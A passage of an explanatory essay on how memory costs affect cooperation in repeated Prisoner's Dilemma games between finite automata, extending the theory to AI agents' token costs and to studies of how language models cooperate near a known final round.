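The same thing happens in longer cycles. A player who defects in a cooperative round gains a point, and the other machine then continues from some state in the cycle. This deters the player only if the skipped rounds would have given a higher average payoff than the whole cycle does. Those rounds must include another cooperative round, where the same condition applies. If we keep going from one such round to the next, we eventually return to an earlier one, having covered the whole cycle one or more times in stretches that each have an above-average payoff. This is impossible because complete cycles yield exactly the average, so at least one defection must be profitable.

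### Taking turns needs no idle threat

The second kind of cycle can survive. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) gives an example called "Give and Take". Both players use the same two-state machine, but one starts in Take and the other in Give. In Take, the machine defects, and it moves to Give only if the opponent cooperates. In Give, it cooperates and then moves to Take whatever the opponent does. The players take turns exploiting each other, and each averages a payoff of 2.

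If one player refuses to give, the other stays in Take and keeps defecting. The machine needs Take in every cycle anyway, so removing this punishment would not save a state. These machines have two states, while the turn-taking machines in the previous section had a third just for punishment.

Neither player can do better by switching machines. Always-defect earns 1 against this machine, because the machine never leaves Take. Always-cooperate alternates between earning 0 and 3, which averages 1.5. No machine of any size earns more than 2, and earning 2 takes two states, since a player must cooperate in one round and defect in the next.

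The turns can also be unequal. If player 1 exploits player 2 in two rounds out of every three, they average 2⅔ and 1⅓. When they take turns, each player must average more than 1, since otherwise it would switch to always-defect, which needs fewer states. The average payoffs of semi-perfect equilibria are therefore (1,1) and the points strictly between (1,3) and (3,1) that machines can reach by repeating a cycle with a whole number of rounds. Two players who take turns earn a total of 4 points a round, compared with 6 if they could cooperate steadily.

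### What remains if players choose only once

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) drops the requirement that players be content with their machines at every round. Each player chooses a machine at the start and keeps it, and the pair of machines need only be a Nash equilibrium of that choice.

The two machines must still be the same size. A best reply never needs more states than the opponent's machine has, so the player with the larger machine could always use fewer.

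The players' actions must also match one to one, except possibly in a phase between the opening rounds and the cycle. If player 1 takes the same action in two rounds, player 2 must also take the same action in both. Otherwise, player 1 could use one state for both rounds and choose its next state based on player 2's action, earning the same payoff with fewer states than its opponent. This extends Rubinstein's argument about neighbouring rounds to rounds that are far apart, including those before the cycle begins.

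Without a cost of memory, the equilibrium payoffs in the game used here fill a four-sided area with corners at (1,1), (1,3⅔), (3,3) and (3⅔,1). According to *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, adding the cost leaves only two line segments, one from (1,1) to (3,3) and the other from (1,3) to (3,1), even though players consider the cost only to break ties. Abreu and Rubinstein call this change a "striking discontinuity".

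The agreements from the previous section fare as follows:

| Agreed cycle | Average payoffs | Possible in a Nash equilibrium with the lexicographic cost? | Possible in a semi-perfect equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C,C) | 3 and 3 | Yes | No |
| (C,C), (D,C) | 3.5 and 1.5 | No | No |
| (C,D), (D,C) | 2 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| (C,C), (D,C), (D,C) | 3.67 and 1 | No | No |
| (C,C) three times, then (D,D) | 2.5 and 2.5 | Yes | No |

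If players choose their machines without randomising, a larger cost per state cannot restore any of the lost agreements. Muhammad and Joseph prove that, in this case, any equilibrium under a positive per-state cost is also an equilibrium under the lexicographic cost.

### The password

Steady cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium if the players use their punishment states at the start. A password machine defects for a fixed number of opening rounds, then cooperates if the opponent also defected in those rounds. Rubinstein's simplest version has two states, Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects, and moves to Cooperative only if the opponent also defects. There it cooperates until the opponent defects, and then returns to Showoff.

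Two such machines both defect in round 1 and cooperate from round 2 on. The opening round does not affect the long-run average, so each earns 3. If one machine defects later, the other returns to Showoff, and the two must defect together again before cooperation can resume.

The state that punishes is also the state that gives the password, so a player cannot remove it for free:

- Always-cooperate never gets past Showoff, because it never defects, and earns 0.
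- Always-defect gives the password, exploits one round of cooperation and then has to give the password again, for an average of (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.
- A machine that earns 3 must defect first and cooperate later, which takes at least two states.

Under these costs, the opening must include some mutual defection before the players settle into cooperation. If both players cooperated from the first round on, a one-state automaton that always cooperates would do just as well. So at least one player must defect during the opening. Because the players' actions match one to one and they later cooperate together, they must also defect together. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* describes this opening punishment as a signal of strength.

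However, the password machine fails Rubinstein's stricter test in round 2. By then, both players have given the password, and neither will need Showoff again unless someone defects. So each can save a state by replacing its machine with always-cooperate, and cooperation breaks down as it did with grim trigger.

The right test depends on when players bear the cost of their states and whether they can change them. If the cost comes only once, when a player builds its machine, the player gains nothing by removing states after round 1, and cooperation can last. If each state has a cost for as long as the player keeps it, and the player can drop states at any time, the password protects cooperation for only one round.

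### Charging for transitions as well

Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, also count the transitions between states as part of a machine's complexity. According to Muhammad and Joseph, the only equilibria under this measure are those in which the machines play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both machines always defect.

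The Give and Take machine shows why taking turns fails. From Take, one arrow leads to Give if the opponent cooperates, and another leads back to Take if it defects. When two of these machines play each other, neither uses the second arrow. If each arrow lowers a player's payoff, the player can replace both with a single arrow from Take to Give, followed whatever the opponent does. The machine then alternates between defecting and cooperating, and always-defect earns 2.5 against it instead of 2.

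More generally, a player responds to a departure from the agreement through a second arrow that leads to a different state. In equilibrium nobody departs, so these arrows go unused. Once the players have dropped them, neither player's moves affect the other's later moves. Each round is then effectively a separate game, and both players defect.

### How much rests on counting states?

Cooperation fails in these results because every state in a player's automaton lowers that player's payoff, even a state that play never uses. If only the states in use counted, grim trigger would earn as much as always-cooperate when both players cooperate, and two grim-trigger players would be in equilibrium again. Rubinstein compares unused states to institutions and human abilities, which he says "degenerate or are readily discarded if they are not used regularly".

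Rubinstein acknowledges weaknesses in his measure of complexity. He writes that a measure must suit whatever the machine represents, that finding measures relevant to economics needs considerable work, and that other measures might include the transition rule. Banks and Sundaram show how much the choice of measure matters, since adding transitions to the count eliminates even turn-taking.

Rubinstein also acknowledges that the lexicographic cost is extreme, because it lets a player adopt an enormously complicated machine for the slightest gain in payoff. The model includes the cost of running a strategy but not the cost of working out which one is best.

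Another objection is that a player who drops its punishment state may be shortsighted. In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares machines while holding the other's machine fixed, so it ignores the possibility that the other will exploit the change. Chen (2010) studies machine games in which a player will not simplify its strategy if doing so gives the other a reason to deviate. Under that rule, a grim-trigger player would have good reason to keep its punishment state, because always-cooperate invites defection. This reasoning seems more sensible if the other player can see the change and respond to it. If the other player cannot see it, dropping the state saves the fee without prompting the other to defect.

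Whether a small cost of memory undoes cooperation also depends on what counts as stable. Muhammad and Joseph report that Binmore and Samuelson (1992) kept the lexicographic cost but asked which machines are stable under a modified form of evolutionary stability. Binmore and Samuelson found that stable outcomes had to maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual cooperation.

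### Idle threats in an AI agent

An AI agent might keep a threat as a line in its instructions or notes, such as "stop supplying any partner that misses a payment". If every partner pays on time, the line never changes what the agent does, but the operator still pays for the model to process it on every call. That charge is much like Rubinstein's fee for keeping an idle state.

An agent could also lose the line without anyone trying to save money. A summariser might leave it out because nothing in the recent record refers to it. Following Anthropic's advice to delete memory files that have gone unread for a long time could remove it more directly. If an agent opens a file about handling cheats only when someone cheats, the file will go unread for as long as the threat deters cheating, and a rule that deletes unread files would then remove it.

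But an agent that loses such a note does not necessarily start cooperating unconditionally. A language model can still work out that it should stop supplying a partner who doesn't pay. This ability is part of the model, which the operator pays for anyway. The loss may only make the agent's response less predictable, and a threat deters less if the other side cannot predict the response.

The other side may also not know that the agent has lost its punishment state. In the theory, each player's machine is a best reply to the other's actual machine, so a missing punishment state immediately gives the other player a reason to cheat. A trading partner who cannot read the agent's notes has no such new reason, and cooperation could continue until somebody tests whether cheating is still punished.

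Rubinstein's stricter test seems more relevant for agents whose notes and summaries change during a relationship. An agent might show at the start that it is willing to refuse a deal, but a later summary could drop the rule behind that refusal. Give and Take suggests a sturdier design, in which the punishment is part of the agent's normal work. For example, a supplier's agent could check for payment before every delivery, releasing the goods if the partner has paid and withholding them otherwise. Because the agent uses this check in every transaction, nobody has a reason to remove it.

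## When does cooperation survive a cost of memory?

Under a per-state cost, unlike the lexicographic one, a player may give up some payoff to save a state. Muhammad and Joseph ask how high this cost, λ, can go before players lose particular agreements. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, their four thresholds are:

| What players can still sustain | Highest cost per state | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every agreement in the folk theorem | 0 | Proved |
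| Steady cooperation, in a Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | Proved |
| Anything except constant defection, in a semi-perfect equilibrium | Between 0.5 and 1 | Conjectured to be 0.5 |
| Anything except constant defection, in a Nash equilibrium | Between 0.5 and 2 | Conjectured to be 0.5 |

### How much a password can cost

Any positive cost per state removes some of the folk theorem's agreements, because it limits the size of machines. Always-defect earns at least 1 with a single state, so a player drops any machine whose extra states cost more than it earns above 1. No average payoff exceeds 4, so at a cost of 0.1 per state no equilibrium machine has more than 31 states. Only finitely many machines fit within that limit, so they can produce only finitely many of the infinitely many payoffs the folk theorem allows.

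Steady cooperation survives higher costs of memory. It depends on the password machine, now with N opening defections and N + 1 states. A machine with N states or fewer can never settle into cooperation with it, because that would take N defections in a row against a defecting opponent and then cooperation, with a separate state for each of those N + 1 rounds. A smaller machine does best by always defecting, which earns 1 in each of N rounds and then 4 in the next, for an average of (N + 4) / (N + 1) per round.

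Switching to always-defect therefore saves N states but lowers the average payoff from 3 to that amount. Cooperation survives as long as the saving is no larger than the loss. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, the highest cost at which a password of N rounds works is

(N(R − P) − (T − R)) / (N(N + 1)),

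which is (2N − 1) / (N(N + 1)) in this game.

| Opening defections | States | Always-defect earns | Highest cost per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.35 |

A password of one opening defection does as well as a password of two, because the second defection takes 0.5 from a player who always defects but requires one more state. At a cost of 0.5 per state, the shorter password still leaves each player better off, with 2 after state costs rather than 1.5.

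Muhammad and Joseph also prove that no other design can sustain cooperation at a higher cost. In any equilibrium with steady cooperation, each machine has a single state for the cooperative phase and uses its other states only in the opening. Those opening states can't keep the machine defecting forever against an opponent that always defects, so that opponent exploits a machine with n states at least once every n rounds.

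Taking turns with the Give and Take machine also survives up to a cost of 0.5, the amount a player would lose by switching to always-cooperate to save a state. Unlike the password, this pair of machines passes Rubinstein's stricter test at every cost up to that limit.

The two limits are equal only because of the payoffs chosen here. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, the formulas would give limits of 1/3 for cooperation and 1 for turn-taking. If it were 3.5, the limits would be 0.75 for cooperation and 0.25 for turn-taking.

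Some other agreement might survive a higher cost than either of these. Two players earn at most 6 points a round between them, and any agreement other than constant defection needs at least two states each. Since each player can get 1 − λ by always defecting, λ = 2 is an upper limit, above which only constant defection is possible. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, the players can only take turns and earn 4 between them, so the same reasoning gives a limit of 1. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the true limit is 0.5 in both cases. A computer search supports the conjecture for five sets of payoffs, but it was exhaustive only for machines with at most two states.

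### Hiding which machine you use

In all these results, each player uses one particular machine, and the other can fit its reply to it. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan) lets each player draw its machine at random, so the opponent knows only the probabilities. As the cost per state shrinks towards zero, the players can then come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give both more than 1.

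Their example is a six-round cycle of one (D,D), two (C,C) and three (C,D). Player 1 averages 1.17 and player 2 averages 3.17. Fixed machines cannot sustain this cycle at any positive cost, because the players' actions do not match one to one. The equilibrium has three phases, whose lengths depend on a large number k:

1. In the punishment phase, both players defect for k³ rounds.
2. In the babbling phase, they alternate between k rounds of mutual cooperation and k rounds of mutual defection, for 2k + 1 blocks in all. The last block has one extra round.
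3. In the regular phase, they repeat the six-round cycle forever.

Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make a lot of small talk and then get down to business. The punishment phase works like a long password, because if the opponent makes a wrong move, the machine usually returns to its first state and both players must repeat k³ rounds of defection.

The babbling phase lets the players run the regular phase with hardly any new states. In player 2's machine, three defecting states from one of the babbling blocks are reused in the regular phase. During the babbling phase, player 1 defects when the machine is in one of these states, and the machine moves to the next state in the block. During the regular phase, player 1 cooperates there, and the machine jumps to the next reused state. Because these three states must accept either action, player 2 cannot use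 them to punish a deviation.

Player 1 has an incentive to exploit the reused states. It earns 0 in half the rounds of the regular phase, always when player 2's machine is in one of those states. If it defected in such a round, the machine would continue the small talk from that point instead of punishing it. The small talk yields about 2 a round, much more than 1.17. But to follow it, player 1 must know how many rounds of defection remain in the block. Switching to cooperation too early or too late can trigger another k³ rounds of punishment.

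Player 2 draws its machine from k/4 possibilities, each of which reuses different states. All of them play identically until player 1 deviates, so player 1 learns nothing before then about which one it faces. Hernández and Solan prove that any sequence of moves after a deviation can avoid punishment by at most one of these machines.

Player 1 could build a bigger machine that tries one guess after another. Each wrong guess brings k³ rounds of punishment, and the machine must remember what to try next while it counts through them, so it needs new states for each count. Beating each additional machine therefore takes at least k³ more states. Doing so raises the expected payoff by at most 12/k, because each machine turns up with probability 4/k and no payoff is more than 3 points above what the player already gets. The search is not worthwhile if each state reduces the payoff by more than 12/k⁴.

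This construction needs memory to have a small cost. If states were free, a player could use a machine large enough to search through every possibility. If they cost too much, the players would give up the agreement and always defect. Hernández and Solan call their automata "outrageously large". For the six-round cycle, the bounds in the proof require k to be above 288. With k = 300, each machine has about 27 million states, and the cost must be about 1.5 billionths of a point per state. The lopsided agreement that gives the players 3.5 and 1.5 points needs only three states per machine when states are free, but would need roughly a million in this construction.

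Abreu and Rubinstein objected that randomising is itself complex, so players who want to limit complexity would avoid it. Hernández and Solan reply that the player who chooses the strategy may have plenty of computing power even if the agent carrying it out has little. A player may also not know which of many different agents it will meet.

The proof covers only two players. With three, a machine may need a different punishment for each opponent, and it is unclear how to use all of those states during normal play. The equilibrium also has the password's weakness, because once the opening is over, a player who could still change its machine would want to drop the k³ punishment states.

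### When machines compete in a population

An equilibrium does not explain how players come to use their machines. In evolutionary models, a population plays the game in pairs, and machines with higher payoffs, after costs, become more common. Occasionally a new machine, called a mutant, appears, and a machine is stable if it can resist the mutant.

Economists have reached three different conclusions about which machines are stable. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, used the lexicographic cost and found that only eventual cooperation is stable. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, charged a small amount per state and obtained a folk theorem, with stable machines at every level between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, also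 used the lexicographic cost but proved that always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable machine.

Volij traces the disagreement to the definitions of stability. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a population that always defects. In the long run, they average 1 against the defectors, as the defectors do against each other, and 3 against their own kind, but they have one more state than the defectors. Binmore and Samuelson compare all of these payoffs first and count states only if the payoffs tie, so tit for tat invades. Volij uses the standard definition, which first compares how the two machines do against the existing population, counting both payoffs and states. Both machines average 1 there, so the extra state keeps tit for tat out.

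The password machine shows how Volij and Cooper differ. Suppose everyone uses this machine, which defects once and then cooperates, returning to the start if the other player defects again. A mutant that defects once and then cooperates whatever happens has the same number of states and plays the same way against everyone in the population, so it can spread by chance. Once it is common, always-defect can invade by exploiting it.

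Volij's definition requires a stable machine to do strictly better than every mutant, which excludes the password machine. Cooper's definition, known as neutral stability, allows the password machine because it requires only that no mutant do better. Cooper attributed the folk theorem to the positive cost, but according to Volij, neutral stability also gives a folk theorem under the lexicographic cost.

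Van Veelen and García (*In and out of equilibrium II*, 2012) simulated populations with the payoffs used here. Cooperation became more common as the cost per state fell and less common as the population grew.

In an endless game, tit for tat loses λ, the cost of its extra memory, in every match compared with always-defect, but gains 2 whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. It therefore does better once more than λ/2 of its matches are against other tit-for-tat players. At a cost of 0.01, that threshold is 0.5%. Two tit-for-tat players are enough to start cooperation in a population of 100, while a population of 10,000 needs about fifty.

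Cooperation tends to unravel as it does between two players, with always-cooperate replacing tit for tat and always-defect then taking over. A lower cost of memory slows the first step because always-cooperate saves less relative to tit for tat.

In the endless game, van Veelen and García found almost no cooperation at a cost of 0.1 per state, but password machines can sustain cooperation in a Nash equilibrium at 0.5 per state. Muhammad and Joseph's threshold shows when a cooperative equilibrium exists, but a population may rarely reach that equilibrium or may soon leave it.

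Cooperation also did not become universal as the cost approached zero. Some machines defect part of the time and protect this pattern of play with threats they never carry out. When the cost per state is close to zero, these unused threats are nearly as stable as they would be with no cost. The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), concludes that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without costs, depending on the cost and the size of the population.

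Earlier simulations by Ho (1996) also suggested that penalizing machines for their size reduces cooperation. Van Veelen and García caution that those runs lasted only 100 generations, probably too few to support strong conclusions.

Reducing a player's payoff each time it changes state would create different incentives. Two grim-trigger players who cooperate never leave their first state, so neither could raise its payoff by dropping its punishment state. Players who take turns would lose some payoff every round because they change state every round.

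### What does an AI agent pay for memory?

An AI agent's memory costs money mainly because the model has to read it repeatedly. *TokenCast* (2026) points out that providers can charge for the retained context again with each new request, so the cost of keeping a piece of text depends on how many calls remain. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that providers steeply discount text the model has already processed.

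Even with the discount, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that rereading old context can become the largest part of the cost. As contexts grew, rereading rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one set of agent records and from 30% to 73% in another. With 100,000 tokens in the context, one simple text search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input.

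The charge for keeping text in memory, which recurs with every call, is the closest thing an agent has to a per-state cost. Changing the memory also costs something, since the model has to write the new text and then process it for the first time, but that charge comes only once.

Other costs of memory work differently. A file in storage adds nothing to the token bill until the model reads it. A developer's work on a strategy is mostly an upfront cost, as in Hernández and Solan's example of an employer who pays to train a salesperson, who then follows the instructions. If this upfront cost were the only one, a password could protect cooperation for the whole relationship.

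The operator pays all of these costs, so an agent has no reason to save tokens unless its operator gives it a budget or tells it to economise. An operator comparing strategies would weigh the total token bill against the value of the deals, much as the theory's players do. An agent with a tight token budget might instead shorten its notes without considering what a threat is worth to the business.

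Keeping a threat in memory probably costs very little in most deals. Suppose a rule for punishing cheats takes 50 tokens, rereading a million tokens costs a dollar, and the agent calls its model once per round. Keeping the rule then costs 0.005 cents a round. If a point in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth a dollar and we treat the rule as one state, cooperation can survive a cost of up to 50 cents a round, which is ten thousand times as much. The rule's cost would reach that limit only if a point were worth a hundredth of a cent. Agents that trade very small amounts, such as payments for single web requests, might come close to the limit, especially if they make many calls per deal.

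The cost is also falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of answering a PhD-level science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

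How fast costs fall depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. If the price of rereading text fell 13-fold a year, the 50-token rule would cost about 170 times less after two years. However, these estimates measure the price of a given level of performance, which can fall faster than the price of a token. Operators may also spend the savings on longer contexts and more calls.

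Any positive cost of memory, however small, stops grim trigger from being an equilibrium between fixed machines. But in van Veelen and García's populations, idle threats last longer as the cost falls. These populations seem a better guide to agents whose operators revise them only occasionally, since few operators would rewrite an agent's rules to save 0.005 cents a round.

Automatic tools may remove such rules anyway. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* explores "context garbage collection", which removes text the agent no longer needs so that later calls cost less. This could discard a threat that protects deals worth thousands of times the savings, as could a policy of deleting unread memory files.

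## Can limited memory create cooperation when the last round is known?

In an endless game, penalizing players for using memory makes cooperation harder to sustain. But when both players know how long the game will last, limited memory can help them cooperate by stopping a player from keeping track of when the game ends.

### Why unlimited players defect from the start

Suppose two players with unlimited memory play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and both know the number. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect then, whatever has happened before. Cooperating in round 99 therefore earns no reward in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends up with 100 points, although steady cooperation would have given each of them 300.

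As Neyman notes, every equilibrium of this game leads to constant defection. To see why, suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and take the last round in which either player might cooperate. After that round, both always defect and earn 1 per round. A player who was going to cooperate in that round could instead defect from then on. The player would gain a point in that round and lose nothing later, since a defector always gets at least 1 per round.

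### Machines too small to count

Two grim-trigger players come close to an equilibrium in the 100-round game. A player facing grim trigger can do better only by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the hundredth, which earns 301 points instead of 300. Any earlier defection loses more points to punishment than it gains.

Cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting only in the 100th takes a machine with 100 states, one for each round. A machine with fewer states would have to return to an earlier one while its partner kept cooperating, and it would then loop without ever defecting. If neither player can have more than 99 states, two grim triggers are in equilibrium and cooperate in all 100 rounds. Scott Aaronson describes this result in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and credits it to Neyman. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the limit makes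 cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Limiting only one player's memory can sustain cooperation in every round but the last. Suppose player 1 can have at most 98 states and player 2 has no limit. Player 1 uses grim trigger, and player 2 cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects in the last. Player 1 would do better to defect in round 99, before player 2 does, but that takes 99 states. Player 1 averages 2.97 per round and player 2 averages 3.01.

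Halpern describes a similar equilibrium in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), where using memory reduces one player's payoff but not the other's. The first player uses tit for tat, and the other defects only in the last round. This works only if the reduction doesn't apply to tit for tat's second state, since otherwise the first player would drop that state, as in the endless game.

### Filling the memory of a larger machine

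A machine with more states than the game has rounds can count to the end. Players can still cooperate if they follow a pattern so complex that keeping up with it takes all the machine's states, leaving none to count the rounds. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein call this "exhausting" the machine.

A design simpler than those in the published proofs shows how this can work in a game of 1,000 rounds. Player 1 has 1,026 states and player 2 has at least as many, so either could count to 1,000. Player 2 begins by choosing a six-move string at random from the ten that start with D and contain three Ds and three Cs, such as DCDCCD. Player 1 must then repeat that string at regular intervals.

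| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Cooperates | Plays the random string |
| 7 to 100 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 101 to 106 | Repeats the string | Cooperates |
| 107 to 906 | Cooperates, and repeats the string after each further 94 rounds | Cooperates |
| 907 to 999 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1,000 | Cooperates | Defects |

If either player deviates, the other defects for the rest of the game. All ten strings have the same number of Cs and Ds, so Player 2 earns the same from each and has no reason to favour one.

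After round 6, player 2 cooperates in every round until the last, so its moves no longer give player 1 any information. Player 1's machine can store the string only in its current state, which must also record how far away the next repetition is. That takes 100 states for each string, or 1,000 for all ten. Another 26 states are enough to read the string at the start and to punish, for a total of 1,026.

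Player 1 could gain up to two points by defecting in round 999, just before player 2 does. To do that after one string, its machine must distinguish the ninth repetition from the eight before it, which takes about 900 states for that string instead of 100. The machine would then have room to store only one other string and would have to drop the remaining eight.

Player 1 loses far more by forgetting those strings than it gains. It can exploit only one string, which player 2 sends in one game out of ten, so the betrayal earns it at most 0.2 points per game on average. In eight games out of ten, player 1 gets its first repetition wrong, faces defection for almost 900 rounds, and loses about 1,800 points. It does better to remember all ten strings and let player 2 defect in the last round. The players then average about 3.0 and 2.9 points per round.

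The same design works for caps of up to about 1,800 states. With a higher cap, player 1 could remember every string and still count to the end after one of them. Player 2 needs longer strings against larger machines, but a few more random moves can fill a much larger memory. For example, there are 92,378 strings of twenty moves that start with D and have ten of each move, and remembering all of them in a block of 100 rounds takes more than nine million states.

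### How large can the machines be?

Neyman proved the first general theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). It covers a game of T rounds between two machines, each with at least T to the power 1/k states and at most T to the power k, where k is any whole number. If T is large enough for the chosen k, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines at random and both average within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 10, for instance, each player averages at least 2.9, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, and the machines may have as many as T to the power 10 states.

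Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) showed that only the smaller machine needs an upper limit on its size, and that this limit can be much higher. The size must be subexponential in T, which means that its logarithm becomes a negligible fraction of T as the game gets longer. The logarithm seems to matter because a random string of s moves can take at most 2^s forms, so the number of random moves needed to fill a memory grows with the logarithm of the memory's size. If that number is small compared with T, the players can cooperate in nearly every round.

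Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's result covers single-round outcomes that give each player more than the other can hold them to, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual cooperation. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) extended the result to the whole range of payoffs in the folk theorem. In a long enough game, players with suitably limited memory can come as close as they like to the lopsided agreement that pays 3.5 and 1.5, even though players with unlimited memory could only defect.

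However, limited memory can create cooperation only if the limited player can get more than it can guarantee itself. Neyman gives a different game in which player 1 can guarantee itself 1 and can never get more. Payoffs of 1 and 3 are feasible, but if player 2 has enough memory, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 and 1.

Cooperation also disappears if both machines can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. In a game of T rounds, a player can face at most 2^T − 1 different histories of the opponent's moves. A machine with one state for each history can play any strategy, so a limit that high excludes none of them and backward induction applies in full. Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports a threshold about half as large from Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, who found that constant defection is the only equilibrium if both machines have at least 2^(T−1) states. For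 100 rounds, that threshold is about 6 followed by 29 zeros.

*On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) replaces the finite automata with Turing machines, which can also write on a tape of unlimited length. It limits the number of internal states but not the tape, so a machine can record the whole history and count the rounds. Players can still come close to full cooperation in equilibrium. Limiting the program can therefore be enough to allow cooperation, even when memory is unlimited.

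These results show that cooperation is possible in principle, but they explain poorly why people cooperate. Halpern and Pass object in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) that the equilibria rely on complex strategies and large automata. Mor and Rosenschein add that a pattern designed to use up a machine's memory fails under noise. In the 1,000-round design, if each player misread 1% of moves, the first error would come after about 50 rounds on average, before player 1 had repeated the string once. That error would usually set off defection for the rest of the game.

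### An agent that can read the round number

Suppose two companies' agents have a contract for 100 deliveries, and each agent's prompt gives the number of the current delivery. Each agent can then recognise the last delivery by comparing that number with 100, which requires no memory.

Neyman mentions machines whose rules depend on the round number as a variation worth studying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, letting machines read the round number brings back constant defection, however few states they have. Such a machine can switch to defecting from any chosen round onwards without adding a state. A player can therefore always defect in what would have been the last cooperative round, and the argument against cooperation between unlimited players requires only that ability.

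Taking away the clock would hardly help, because an agent can count in its notes by replacing "delivery 41" with "delivery 42". Filling the agent's memory is also impractical, because a partner would need about as many random moves as there are rounds. Labelling the threshold number of states for a 100-round game takes at most 99 bits, which fit in thirteen characters of text. For 1,000 rounds, 125 characters are enough, so an agent that can reliably keep two sentences of notes already has the memory of an unlimited player in a game of that length.

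If such agents cooperate in the last round, it must be because of how they choose their moves, not because they have too few states.

### What language models do near a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and told them how many rounds each game would last. In ten-round games, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models behaved in very different ways:

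- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and still did so 57% of the time in round 10.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then never in round 10.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round, according to the experiments that Affonso cites.

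Only GPT-5 Nano comes close to defecting in every round, as backward induction predicts for two unlimited players. But Opus and Gemini faced fixed strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger, and the best reply to either of those is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which is similar to what Gemini 3 Pro did. Opus passed up an extra payoff whenever it cooperated in round 10. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction. Opus cooperated less as the rounds went on, but this may have little to do with the approaching end. Some of its opponents always defected, and Opus cooperated after only 4.5% of its opponents' defections, compared with 93% of their cooperative moves.

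This behavior also changes between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, so an operator cannot assume that an updated agent will still behave the same way at the end of a contract.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave smaller and older models a group version of the dilemma. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the group as a whole gains. Human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while those of the Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose.

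The largest of these models, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a chance that the game would continue than when it gave a fixed length. Yet when the prompt identified the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. It seems to have responded to whether the game was fixed or open-ended without working out what the last round implied. Affonso's results for Gemini suggest that more capable models do work this out.

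A model that knows the current round but not the last one cannot use backward induction. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted fifteen rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The first version of the paper compared this with the constant defection that theory predicts when players know the game's length. The revised version dropped the comparison because players who expect the game to continue can cooperate in equilibrium.

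A known chance of ending also allows cooperation. If a game continues after each round with the same probability, that probability serves as the discount factor δ, and no round is certain to be the last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models the chance that a match would end after each round. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5, instead of the 4 used here, so steady cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the chance of continuing was at least one half.

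| Chance of ending after each round | Can steady cooperation be an equilibrium? | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | Yes | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | No | 2.2% | 95.7% |

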